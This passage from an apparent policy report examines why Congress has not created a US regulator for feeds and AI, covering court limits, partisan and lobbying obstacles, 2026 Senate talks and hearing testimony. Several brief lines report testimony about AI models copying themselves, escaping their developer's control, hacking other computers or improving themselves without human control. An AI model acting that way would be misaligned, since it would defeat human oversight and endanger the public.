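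The decision formally covers only the FTC, but the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that Congress probably can no longer protect the members of any commission that uses executive power against private parties from removal without cause. That would include almost any regulator of algorithms, and a new agency could not claim the "distinct historical tradition" that saved the Federal Reserve's protection.

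Congress could make the commission harder for one party to control. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring a minimum number of members, or more than a simple majority, before an agency acts. If the commission had five seats, with at most three for one party, and needed four votes for any decision, members of the president's party could not punish a company by themselves. These rules would do less to protect users, because the president could still stop the agency from acting by firing the other members and leaving their seats empty.

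According to Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump’s dismissal powers*, Roberts also wrote that Congress may create independent agencies to help with its own functions. The president might therefore be unable to fire the members of a body that studied feeds and advised Congress but did not write rules or sue anyone. It is less clear whether such a body could force companies to hand over data, because the Court counts carrying out a congressional mandate "against private parties" as executive power.

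### The five powers in court

Of the five powers that the FDA uses, inspection is the one courts would be most likely to uphold for feeds. Courts have long enforced agencies' demands for business records, provided the records are relevant, the demand is not too broad, and the company can object to a judge before it faces a penalty. Under these rules, the agency could read the video app's A/B test results. A company would have a serious First Amendment objection mainly if officials had chosen to inspect it because of its views.

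The agency's power to punish companies would also be fairly secure, but it might have to go to court to use it. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that a person facing a civil fine for securities fraud has a right to a jury, so the Securities and Exchange Commission could not impose the fine through its own judge. A new agency could avoid most of this problem by seeking fines in federal court, though that is slower. It would also need a rule clear enough to give companies fair warning.

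A regulator's power to write rules is contested, and much depends on what the rule regulates. A limit on nighttime notifications regulates timing, regardless of content. California's ban on personalized feeds for minors without a parent's consent has so far survived in court, though companies can still challenge it platform by platform. A rule requiring a video app to show more educational videos would probably fail, because the government would be choosing what people see.

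Testing is contested for similar reasons, and no court seems to have decided whether an agency may require a randomized trial of a feed. In the closest precedent, a federal appeals court in 2024 blocked a California requirement that companies assess whether their designs could expose children to harmful material, because the requirement made them judge speech on the state's behalf. That ruling weighs against broad mandates, but a trial that counted hours of use after midnight would avoid the objection. Companies could still argue that such a trial is too burdensome, but they already run A/B tests constantly.

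Courts would probably not let an agency require advance approval for most feeds. They are especially suspicious of laws that require official permission before speaking. *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) allowed the licensing of films only if the censor decided quickly, went to court to block a film and carried the burden of proof there. The FDA's procedure has almost none of these safeguards, since a company must prove its case and may wait ten months. An agency could argue that a ranking formula based only on user behavior is a product and not speech, but it would have to win that argument before it could require approval.

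Requiring a license for an AI model because it can hack into hospitals has a better chance in court, since the danger does not depend on the opinions the model expresses. But a developer could cite a 1999 case in which a federal appeals panel held that requiring a license to export encryption source code was an unconstitutional restraint on speech. The full court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the courts settled the question.

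### What the law forbids and what uncertainty discourages

Settled law rules out little. Congress cannot give fixed tenure to commissioners who enforce rules against companies, and no government can make a platform balance the opinions in its feed. Section 230 blocks many claims over what users post, but Congress can change it. No Supreme Court decision prevents Congress from creating an agency that inspects feeds, requires data on teenagers' sleep and takes companies to court.

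Legal uncertainty can discourage officials from regulating. A platform can challenge a law soon after a governor signs it, and an agency with a few hundred lawyers has to consider whether a case is worth years of appeals. Legislators may also drop a provision that would have survived in court. *Moody* helps officials somewhat, because a company that challenges a whole law must now address everything the law covers, not just its worst application.

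The same uncertainty has become expensive for the companies. More than 6,000 cases are pending in two large groups, one in California's courts and one in federal court. *Social Media Addiction Cases Are Settling Before Trial. What Does It Mean?* (Bansal, 2026) reports that Snap, Meta, TikTok and YouTube all settled with two teenagers shortly before or during the most recent Los Angeles trial. Gregory Dickinson, a law professor, told Bansal that the companies had decent defenses, especially on causation, but were settling even cases they might win to avoid a massive verdict. These settlements set no precedent, so a legislature writing a law on feeds still has to guess what the First Amendment allows.

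## Why Congress has not created an agency

No court decision stops Congress from creating an agency to inspect feeds, so its reasons for not doing so are mostly political. Observers blame old policy choices, the Senate's rules, party conflict, lobbying or fear of China, but some of these explanations fit the events much better than others.

### The choices of the 1990s

In 1972 Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment to advise it on subjects from acid rain to electronic surveillance. The office had no regulatory power. In 1995 a new Republican majority that had promised to shrink government, starting with Congress, stopped funding the office, which cost about $22 million a year. Without it, members relied more on companies and lobbyists to explain new products.

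Two years later, the Clinton administration published its *Framework for Global Electronic Commerce*. Its first principle was that the private sector should lead, and it called on governments to avoid undue restrictions on online business. This was a reasonable policy for a young industry. Google did not exist yet, and no company ran a feed used by a large share of the country's teenagers.

These decisions explain why the internet began without a regulator, but not why Congress has not created one in the decades since. Congress made an exception as early as 1998, when it passed the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act after the FTC found that most children's websites collected personal information. Congress has also recovered some expertise. Its audit office set up a technology assessment team in 2019, and Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who has written one of the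 main AI bills, has a master's degree in artificial intelligence.

In 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, held private "AI Insight Forums" where senators heard from executives, researchers and advocates. Hickok and Rotenberg, who objected to the secrecy at the time, call it a consequential mistake in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (2026). The forums produced a list of priorities in 2024 but no broad law. According to Axios' *Capitol Hill's AI flops in review* (2024), Schumer said that he and House Speaker Mike Johnson had agreed to finish AI legislation that year, but that Senate Republicans walked away after the elections. That is one party's account, but it suggests that senators' lack of knowledge about AI was not the main problem by then.

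### How a bill gets stuck

Bills usually start in committee, and many committees have jurisdiction over AI. Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, says it touches every standing committee in the Senate. Among the bills pending in September 2026, one would put AI safety in the Commerce Department, another would have the Energy Department test models, and a third would let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns. Different committees oversee these departments, so choosing among the bills also means choosing which members of Congress will supervise the industry.

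A bill that gets out of committee normally needs 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to end debate. Senator Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, wrote in a letter released after the midterm elections that his party could hold as many as 56 seats (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026). Even then, Democrats would need four Republican votes to pass a bill, and President Trump could veto it. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers. Budget bills can pass the Senate with a simple majority, but their provisions have to be mainly about spending or revenue, which rules out most of what a regulator does.

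Senators can skip these steps by asking for unanimous consent, but a single objection stops the request. Opponents blocked an AI bill from Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat. In September 2026 John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, planned to request consent for a bill requiring an AI "kill switch" that companies would control. In *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026), Kennedy said his idea seemed like the only one that could pass soon.

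The Senate's rules cannot be the whole explanation, because the bill most relevant to the video app, the Kids Online Safety Act, passed the Senate 91 to 3 in July 2024. It would have required platforms to take reasonable care that their design features did not cause minors certain harms, including compulsive use. House leaders never brought it to a final vote.

### Disagreement over what platforms should remove

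Johnson said he supported the aim of the Kids Online Safety Act but worried about its effect on free speech. The bill's list of harms included depression and eating disorders, which can depend on what a teenager sees as well as how long she watches. Some conservatives feared that officials would use the bill against posts opposing abortion, while some gay and transgender groups feared being targeted themselves.

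The parties have disagreed for years about what platforms do wrong. Republicans mostly complain that companies remove too many conservative posts, while Democrats mostly complain that they leave up too much hate speech and misinformation. In 2020 both Donald Trump and Joe Biden called for the repeal of Section 230, for nearly opposite reasons. A majority can agree that platforms have too much power and still not agree on what a regulator should require them to do.

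Even a body with no power to remove posts can set off this dispute. In 2022, the Department of Homeland Security announced a Disinformation Governance Board to coordinate the department's own work on false information. Critics compared the board, which had no such power, to the Ministry of Truth in George Orwell's *1984*. The department suspended it after three weeks and later abolished it.

A regulator could avoid much of this by measuring hours of use after midnight and ignoring what people watch. But members of Congress also have to trust the people who would run it, and the FTC has given both parties reasons for distrust. In 2023 House Republicans accused the agency, then under a Democratic chair, of harassing Twitter after Elon Musk bought it. In 2025, under a Republican chair, the FTC investigated Media Matters, a liberal group that had criticized Musk's company, and a federal judge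 blocked its demand for documents, finding that it was probably retaliation.

*Trump v. Slaughter* gives Democrats another reason to hesitate. Trump could probably fire the members of any commission they created in 2027 at will, so they might prefer to wait for a president they trust. Republicans could decide to wait for the same reason under a Democratic president.

### Preemption as the price of a bargain

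Companies that accept federal rules usually want those rules to replace state laws, because one national standard costs less to follow than dozens of different ones. Supporters of regulation can therefore offer this replacement, called preemption, in exchange for industry support. But state laws are what many supporters are least willing to give up, because most existing regulation is at the state level.

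Congress tried this bargain on privacy before AI, and it failed both times. In July 2022 a House committee approved the American Data Privacy and Protection Act by 53 votes to 2. Speaker Nancy Pelosi of California objected that it would weaken her state's privacy protections, and Maria Cantwell, the Washington Democrat who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, thought its enforcement was weak. Neither chamber voted on the bill.

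In May 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws into a budget bill. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, tied the ban to broadband funding to fit the budget rules. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, negotiated a five-year version with him and then abandoned it. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

The margin overstates the opposition to the ban. Cruz himself voted to remove it once he was clearly going to lose, and only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep it. The proposal was also an unusually bad deal for supporters of regulation, because it took away state laws without replacing them with a federal standard.

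The White House then tried to weaken state laws without Congress. In a December 2025 executive order, Trump set up a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws and threatened to withhold some broadband money. An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself, so the administration also asked Congress to preempt state AI laws. In March 2026 it advised Congress to rely on existing agencies and not create a new rulemaking body for AI.

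In June, Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, made a more serious offer in a 269-page draft bill. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the draft would require AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks, with penalties of up to $1 million a day for violating its safety requirements. In return, it would for three years override state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. State laws on how people use or deploy models would remain in force, probably including the limits on feeds and companion chatbots.

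Trahan's office said the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", with state attorneys general still able to enforce the new standards. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake". He argued that it would turn the minimum set by state laws into a maximum and stop legislators from responding to new harms. His group had run advertisements in Trahan's state before the draft came out. The three-year limit on preemption partly addresses his objection, since states would regain their powers if Congress did nothing, but frontier models can change enormously in that time.

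The draft also divided Democrats. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) described one group that favored compromise with Republicans and another that wanted sweeping rules. In September the party's House leader, Hakeem Jeffries, cited Trahan's work as an example of what Democrats were doing on AI, but some Democrats still disliked the bill because of preemption.

### What lobbying and election money can prove

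Meta reported spending about $26 million on federal lobbying in 2025, and OpenAI about $3 million. These totals cover all their federal lobbying, including on taxes and trade, so they do not show how much either company spent on AI rules.

Election spending is larger, and the AI industry funds both sides, though not equally. Leading the Future, a group of political committees that opposes strict state AI laws, said it raised $125 million in 2025. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group Carson helps lead that supports candidates who favor AI safeguards.

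These figures show that companies expect Congress to matter, but not that money changed anyone's vote, since donors often give to politicians who already agree with them. The 2025 moratorium is good evidence against the simplest version of the lobbying explanation, because major technology companies and investors wanted it and it failed almost unanimously.

Lobbying may work better at keeping a bill from reaching a vote. Meta opposed the Kids Online Safety Act, and the House never held a final vote on it. Johnson's concerns about speech would explain the lack of a vote equally well, and there is no roll call to examine. Stronger evidence would be private messages, or drafts that changed to match a company's wording after a meeting.

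### Competition with China

Opponents of an agency often argue that regulation would let China overtake the United States in AI. Johnson said in September 2026 that companies could regulate themselves and that a moratorium on AI development would make America lose its edge. Cruz made a similar argument after a Senate hearing in May 2025, where he asked four witnesses about adopting heavy European-style rules. Fox Business' *China winning AI race would be 'catastrophic,' says Ted Cruz* quotes him as saying that all four thought it would be disastrous. All four were technology company executives, though he described them as coming from different parts of the AI world.

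At the same hearing, Cruz called standards a "code word for regulation", according to IAPP's *US Senate hearing gives a preview of AI on Cruz control*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had asked the Senate for a licensing agency two years earlier, but now he suggested that the industry could work out its own standards.

The argument is strongest against rules that would delay the release of frontier models. A ten-month review like the FDA's could hold back an American developer while a Chinese rival released its model, and other countries might then adopt the rival's model. Hickenlooper wants the United States to race China and still regulate frontier models like nuclear weapons and airplanes, according to *Newly reelected Sen. John Hickenlooper sketches Democrats' AI line* (Gioino, 2026).

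The argument is weak for feeds. Requiring the video app to measure its effect on teenagers' sleep would not slow anyone's AI research. China itself has regulated recommendation algorithms since March 2022, requiring companies to register certain algorithms with the government and let users switch off personalized recommendations. Those rules also serve censorship, so they are a poor model for the United States, but they show that a country can supervise feeds and still compete in AI.

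### The talks between Cruz, Thune and Klobuchar

In September 2026 Cruz, Senate Majority Leader John Thune of South Dakota and Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, came closer to a deal on frontier models than any other group in Congress. Thune and Klobuchar had already moved a milder AI bill through committee in the previous Congress. Cruz had changed his position more than they had. According to Roll Call's *Ted Cruz looks to advance Trump AI strategy with new framework* (2025), he had proposed a year earlier letting companies request two-year waivers from federal regulations.

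The three never published a text, so what is known of the terms comes from aides, a lobbyist and others who spoke to reporters. Rozen (2026), in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, reported three main parts of the proposal. Developers of the most advanced models would have a "duty of care" to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The bill would also stop states from enforcing their own laws on certain risks, such as the use of AI to design biological weapons. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) added that the commerce secretary might be able to request proof that developers were taking reasonable steps.

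On September 10, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators might introduce a bill the following week. By the next morning, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) described disputes over how far the bill should go. On September 29, Cruz and Klobuchar said the committee would not act before the election, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). The White House accord, in which technology companies promised to police themselves, came the same day.

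The main dispute was over who would control testing of the models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Cantwell, by then the Commerce Committee's senior Democrat, wanted mandatory testing by scientists at the Energy Department's national laboratories. Klobuchar said developers should have to work with government experts. Cantwell also opposed overriding state laws if the federal standard was too weak.

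The calendar made agreement harder. The House had only one week scheduled before the election, and the Senate had three. In the Senate's last week, the only AI measure with a plausible chance of passing was a fairly weak one on electricity costs, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026). But Cruz blamed the lack of bipartisan agreement, not the schedule. He had canceled a committee session on AI before the August recess, saying he wanted to focus on child safety.

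Trump's opposition probably mattered too. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that he called the alarm about AI a "hoax" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Several senators said Republicans had not discussed AI regulation in depth at their policy lunch that week. Trump also claimed he already had "tremendous" power over AI companies, and his administration had used export controls in June to force Anthropic to withdraw two models. The Senate bill would have written a similar power into law and let companies appeal, so it would have limited the president as well as the companies.

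Nobody outside the talks can tell which obstacle was decisive. The disagreements over testing and preemption are the best documented, and they would have remained even if Congress had had more time. Other bipartisan bills did no better at the time. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, were pressing party leaders for a vote on their bill.

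Even a deal would not have created a dedicated regulator for interactive algorithms. The reported terms covered only the most advanced AI models, and the Commerce Department would apparently have taken on the new duties.

### The dispute over a select committee

Democrats won both chambers in the November midterms and will gain control and subpoena power on January 3, 2027 (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*). Hickok and Rotenberg report that more than half of voters said AI and data centers were a crucial or major factor in their choice. The question combined the two subjects, so some of those voters may have cared more about their electricity bills than about AI safety.

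Senate Democrats first have to decide which of them will write any law. In September, Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico called for a bipartisan select committee on AI (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). Ruben Gallego of Arizona wrote to Thune and Schumer asking for one from the start of the new Congress. His request followed the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who warned that the industry was rushing to build AI systems that could improve themselves and destroy humanity (Senator Gallego's office, *Gallego Urges Senate Leadership to Establish Bipartisan Senate Select Committee*).

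Hickenlooper took up the idea in his November 19 letter to Schumer and Van Hollen, who are competing to lead the new majority. He wrote that a select committee could complement the existing ones and keep constant attention on AI. Van Hollen replied with a different plan, which calls for a joint committee of the two chambers to develop bipartisan legislation, stronger oversight by the existing committees, and the return of the Office of Technology Assessment (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*). Schumer's spokesperson said Schumer had been working for months with the incoming committee chairs on an AI agenda.

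The Senate can create a select committee without the approval of the House or the president. The resolution that creates the committee determines whether it can send bills to the full Senate or only hold hearings and investigate. A committee that could write bills might settle the contest between the Commerce and Energy departments, but the existing chairs would have to give up some of their authority. One that could only investigate would be easier to create but would not settle the contest.

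Congress has a poor record of reorganizing its committees even after a catastrophe. It created the Department of Homeland Security about 14 months after the attacks of September 11, 2001. In 2004 the commission that investigated the attacks found that the department's leaders answered to at least 88 committees and subcommittees, and it urged Congress to consolidate them. Congress consolidated them only slightly.

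In his letter, Hickenlooper suggests considering a ban on AI systems that improve themselves without human control, but he does not ask for a new regulator. The one office Van Hollen wants to bring back would advise Congress. Giella counted 16 public supporters for Schumer and six for Van Hollen, with 31 senators undecided or unclear. The Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI* (2026) described a party still debating how to establish safeguards quickly. In December, the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI's Worst Harms* (2026) reported that Democrats thought the rapid growth of AI demanded action.

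### Whether new agencies need a disaster

Some people expect Congress to create an agency only after AI causes a disaster. The FDA's history partly supports them. In 1937 a company dissolved a new drug in a poisonous liquid and sold it as "Elixir Sulfanilamide", which killed more than 100 people, many of them children. The company had not tested the mixture for safety, and no law required it to. The FDA could seize the product only because "elixir" implied that it contained alcohol, which it did not. In 1938 Congress required companies to show that new drugs were safe before selling them.

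The FDA already existed by then, and the Senate had been considering a stronger drug law since 1933. The deaths led Congress to pass a stalled bill. Similarly, Elizabeth Warren, then a Harvard law professor, proposed an agency for consumer credit in 2007, before the worst of the financial crisis. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in 2010, when Democrats held large majorities, and the final bill got exactly 60 votes in the Senate. A disaster helped in both cases, but supporters also had a proposal ready and enough votes to pass it.

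Once an agency exists, it is easy to credit a disaster for its creation and forget the disasters that led to no agency. The Facebook documents of 2021 led to hearings but no regulator. Congress created the FTC in 1914 after years of argument about monopolies, and no single catastrophe prompted it. Feeds may be especially unlikely to produce an event like the elixir deaths, because lost sleep is spread across millions of people and nobody can trace it to a single product.

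Congress has regulated technology without waiting for a mass disaster, but it has usually chosen a narrow target and given the work to existing agencies.

| Law | How it passed | What it does | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, 1998 | As part of a large spending bill | Requires a parent's consent before websites collect data from children under 13 | FTC and state attorneys general |
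| FOSTA, 2018 | 388–25 in the House, 97–2 in the Senate | Removes some Section 230 protection in cases about sex trafficking | Prosecutors and victims who sue |
| TikTok divestiture law, 2024 | As part of a foreign aid package | Required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or face a US ban | Justice Department |
| Take It Down Act, 2025 | 409–2 in the House, unanimous consent in the Senate | Requires platforms to remove certain sexual images within 48 hours of a request | FTC, with prosecutors for its criminal provisions |

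The Take It Down Act passed the Senate by unanimous consent, the same procedure that blocks so many other bills. No senator wanted to defend publishing intimate images without consent, and the bill did not displace state laws. The TikTok law shows that fear of China can also produce regulation. The House first approved a version eight days after sponsors introduced it, although TikTok was one of the country's most popular apps. After the deadline for a sale passed in January 2025, Trump repeatedly postponed enforcement.

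## What was said in the Senate hearings

Senators have mostly explored the idea of an AI agency at hearings. A committee can subpoena witnesses, but it usually invites them, and executives can decline. Witnesses submit written statements, speak briefly and then take questions from each senator. Lying to Congress is a crime, and the committee usually publishes a transcript, so anyone can check what a company's chief executive said.

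The hearing transcripts are good evidence of what people were willing to support in public, but weaker evidence of what they would have accepted in a bill. A hearing has no legal force, so an executive who asks senators for regulation can lobby against it afterwards, and a senator who praises an agency may never vote for one. The majority party also picks most of the witnesses, and senators rarely have time to pursue an evasive answer.

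### The platform hearings of 2019 and 2021

In June 2019 a Senate Commerce subcommittee led by John Thune held a hearing on persuasive technology, meaning products designed to change what people do. Tristan Harris, a former Google design ethicist, said platforms had so much power over their users that the law should treat them more like doctors or lawyers, who must put their patients' or clients' interests first. Stephen Wolfram, a computer scientist, suggested letting users choose an outside company to rank their feeds. Google's witness, Maggie Stanphill, said persuasive technology was not a core part of how the company designed its products.

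In April 2021 a Judiciary subcommittee questioned policy executives from Facebook, Twitter and YouTube about how their algorithms amplified posts. The executives described their efforts to limit harmful material and give users more control. Harris, testifying again, replied that the companies' business model still depended on capturing attention. Chris Coons, the Delaware Democrat who led the hearing, was open to both voluntary changes and regulation, while Ben Sasse, a Nebraska Republican, warned against rushing.

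Frances Haugen asked Congress to create a dedicated oversight body on October 5, 2021, when she testified to the Commerce Committee's consumer protection subcommittee about the documents she had taken from Facebook. She said the only people trained to analyze a platform's experiments had learned to do it inside the companies, so the government needed "a regulatory home where someone like me could do a tour of duty". She also wanted Congress to change Section 230 so that companies could be liable for their ranking decisions, and thought Facebook would then stop ranking by engagement. She opposed breaking up the company.

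Facebook replied that Haugen had worked there for less than two years and had never attended a decision-making meeting with its top executives, though it agreed that the internet needed standard rules. Her lack of seniority matters for claims about what Zuckerberg intended, but much less for her point about staffing. An agency with a few engineers who had worked on ranking algorithms could interpret the video app's A/B test and know what else to ask for.

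### Three proposals on May 16, 2023

The Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy and technology held its first hearing on AI rules six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who led the hearing, opened by playing a recording of remarks that ChatGPT had written, read by software that had cloned his voice from his speeches. He then said that Congress had failed to act in time on social media and should not repeat the mistake with AI.

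Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for the strongest powers over the most capable models. He proposed an agency that could grant and withdraw licenses and make developers meet safety standards, according to the official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024). Models would have to pass tests for dangerous abilities, such as copying themselves and escaping their developer's control, and independent experts would audit the results.

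Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, asked which models would need a license. Altman said a threshold based on computing power would be easiest, but he preferred one based on what a model could do, with lighter rules for small companies and open-source developers. His two examples were the ability to help create new biological agents and the ability to "persuade, manipulate, influence a person's behavior or a person's beliefs".

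Taken literally, the second example would cover companion chatbots and perhaps the video app's recommender. Altman probably did not intend that. He had offered to send Ossoff a more thoughtful answer later, and he told another senator that licensing was for future systems, not for what models could do in 2023. He also said OpenAI did not design its products to maximize engagement, partly because it was short of computer chips. When Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat, asked whether OpenAI would ever sell advertising, Altman said, "I wouldn't say never." OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in early 2026.

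Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University, wanted a Cabinet-level organization and a safety review like the FDA's. Before releasing a system to something like 100 million people, a company would have to make a safety case, a reasoned argument that the benefits outweigh the harms, for outside scientists to examine. The agency would monitor the system after release and could order a recall. Marcus also suggested that companies could first release a system to a million or 10 million people, so that problems would appear while fewer people were exposed.

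A trigger based on the number of users suits feeds better than one based on capability. If the video app had 100 million users, the agency Marcus proposed could examine it even though the new weight on watch time required no new model. But Marcus was describing the release of a new system, and he did not say whether later changes would need another review. Without further reviews, the agency would not examine most versions of a feed that changes every week.

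Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, preferred "precision regulation", meaning rules for particular uses of AI, with the strictest for the riskiest uses. Companies would have to tell people when they were dealing with AI and assess high-risk systems for bias and other effects on the public. She wanted to start with existing agencies because waiting for a new one could delay action on current harms. Senator Coons objected that those agencies lacked money and legal powers, and she agreed.

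When Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, asked Montgomery whether the country should have a new agency to regulate the technology, she said, "I don't think so." Booker later asked whether she could imagine a need for a specialized agency, and she said, "Oh, absolutely." IBM seems to have opposed general regulation of the technology without ruling out a specialist body. Mazie Hirono, a Hawaii Democrat, doubted that rules for particular uses would be enough, since the same chatbot can write a joke or help someone commit election fraud. Her objection applies much less to the video app, which has one main use.

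### Which senators wanted an agency

The law firm Pillsbury counted four senators at the hearing as supporters of an agency: Graham, Booker, Richard Durbin of Illinois and Peter Welch of Vermont. Others raised doubts about how it would work.

| Senator | View of an agency | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Graham, Republican | In favor | Nuclear plants need licenses, and an agency could be nimbler than Congress |
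| Welch, Democrat | In favor | Congress cannot keep up with the speed of technology |
| Booker, Democrat | In favor | Several federal agencies regulate cars |
| Durbin, Democrat | Hoped for one | A hands-off policy on platforms had turned out badly, though a US agency could not control foreign developers |
| Blumenthal, Democrat | Open to one | It would fail without enough money and scientists |
| Hirono, Democrat | Unsure | She could not picture a licensing scheme for so vast a technology |
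| Kennedy, Republican | Unconvinced | He was "not sure" he agreed with an FDA-style review |
| Hawley, Republican | Doubtful | Companies usually capture the agencies that regulate them |

The supporters did not all want the same agency. Graham wanted one that could put an AI developer out of business by taking away its license. Welch wanted a commission to deal with both social media and AI. Of the two proposals, only Welch's would clearly have covered the video app.

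Hawley proposed an alternative, a federal right to sue for anyone harmed by generative AI. "Why don't we just let people sue you?" he asked. Marcus answered that a lawsuit could take a decade or more and that existing law had gaps, for example on mass-produced misinformation. Hawley thought the threat of a huge judgment would change companies' behavior much sooner. The 2026 verdicts and settlements over social media partly support both men. The companies paid billions, but only years after many of the plaintiffs had begun using the apps as children.

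Blumenthal told the witnesses that Congress could create ten new agencies, but without enough resources, "you guys will run circles around them". Marcus shared Hawley's worry about capture and warned that expensive rules could keep small companies out while changing little at the large ones. Altman made a similar point about small companies, although a licensing system would have given his own company some protection from new competitors.

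Jones Day's *Senate Hearings Signal Bipartisan Drive for AI Regulation* (2023) described three models that senators and witnesses discussed at this hearing and at another that day on the government's own use of AI. Under the mildest, each agency would have a chief AI officer, and these officers would form a council. Under the second, a new agency would set standards for how people use AI. Under the third, a new agency would license AI systems and could revoke the licenses. Jones Day noted that licensing had support from both parties and thought Congress might act.

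### July and September 2023

The same subcommittee held another hearing on July 25, with three witnesses who were more worried about catastrophe. Blumenthal was more definite than before, saying he thought the country needed some kind of regulatory agency that would also fund research on countermeasures to dangerous AI.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned that within two or three years AI might help many more people carry out biological attacks. He asked for tighter security around AI chips and models, and for tests that every powerful new model would have to pass before release, some of them run by outsiders and government security experts. He also wanted more money for NIST to work on measurement, because he said the science of testing was at an early stage and developers could not reliably find all of a model's dangerous behavior without releasing it widely.

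Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal and a pioneer of deep learning, wanted the government to license the people and organizations that build powerful systems. Licensees would have to evaluate and reduce possible harm and allow independent audits, and the government would restrict systems with unacceptable risks. Bengio also asked for international coordination and much more safety research.

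Stuart Russell, who had published the comparison with the FDA a few weeks earlier with Andrew Critch, focused on behavior that should be banned in any system, such as copying itself, breaking into other computers and helping terrorists make biological weapons. A developer would have to take a system off the market if it did any of these things. Russell rejected the excuse that such behavior was too hard to prevent.

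These proposals are mostly compatible, but Amodei had identified a serious problem for all of them. An agency can refuse a license only if its tests reveal the danger, and Russell's recalls begin only after a system has misbehaved. None of the three witnesses focused on feeds at this hearing, although Russell had written about them elsewhere.

By September 12, when the subcommittee met again, Blumenthal and Hawley had published their own outline for a licensing body. This was a partial shift from Hawley's position in May, though the outline also included the right to sue that he had favored. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, praised the outline. He considered licensing indispensable for some high-risk uses and advanced models, and wanted "safety brakes" that would let people shut down AI systems running critical infrastructure such as the electricity grid.

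William Dally, chief scientist at the chipmaker Nvidia, preferred to regulate AI according to its use. Regulators already oversaw many of the industries that were adopting AI, he said, and they could add licensing or certification where the risk was high. He also told senators that no country or company controlled a chokepoint in AI development. Nvidia had an interest in this argument, because limits on training large models would reduce demand for its chips.

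Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University, thought much of the discussion was about half measures. He said transparency, ethical principles and efforts to reduce bias were useful but would not stop companies from using AI to exploit people. For example, a facial recognition system that works equally well on everyone is also a better surveillance tool. He asked for outright bans on some systems and for a duty of loyalty, which would forbid companies from designing products that work against the people who trust them.

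The duty Hartzog proposed fits the video app better than the other proposals from these two hearings, because it would apply to an ordinary product with no catastrophic abilities. Someone would still have to decide when a feed works against its users, for example whether it does so when a teenager loses sleep she needs because she stays up watching videos she enjoys.

### What Altman said in May 2025

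Altman returned to the Senate on May 8, 2025, for a Commerce Committee hearing called "Winning the AI Race". Ted Cruz led it, and the other witnesses were Smith, Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD and Michael Intrator of the cloud company CoreWeave. Cruz asked how harmful it would be if America followed the European Union and created "a heavy handed prior approval government regulatory process for AI". Altman said this would be "disastrous" (Senate Commerce Committee, *Winning the AI Race*, 2025).

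| Subject | Altman in May 2023 | Altman in May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Government approval | Wanted "a new agency that licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" | On Cruz's prior approval process: "I think that would be disastrous." |
| Standards | Wanted "specific tests that a model has to pass before it can be deployed" | On whether NIST needs to set standards: "I do not think we need it. It can be helpful." |
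| Regulation in general | "regulatory intervention by governments will be critical" | Supported some policy but warned that "it is easy for it to go too far" |
| The race with China | An agency might slow American companies so that "China or somebody else makes faster progress" | Wanted "sensible regulation that does not slow us down" |

The two positions are closer than the word "disastrous" suggests. Cruz's question included the phrase "heavy handed" and referred to the European Union, and Altman had never asked for European rules. When Altman explained his answer, he talked about access to data, chips and infrastructure and did not mention safety tests. He told Brian Schatz that self-regulation was not enough, and he agreed with Amy Klobuchar that rules should depend on risk.

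Even so, Altman's position had changed. In 2023, when Kennedy asked what rules he would make, the first he listed was a license that developers would need before releasing a model, which is a form of prior approval. In 2025 he volunteered no proposal for an agency or a license, and said he was nervous about anyone setting standards too early. He was not just reacting to Cruz, since according to IAPP he had made similar remarks at its privacy summit that year.

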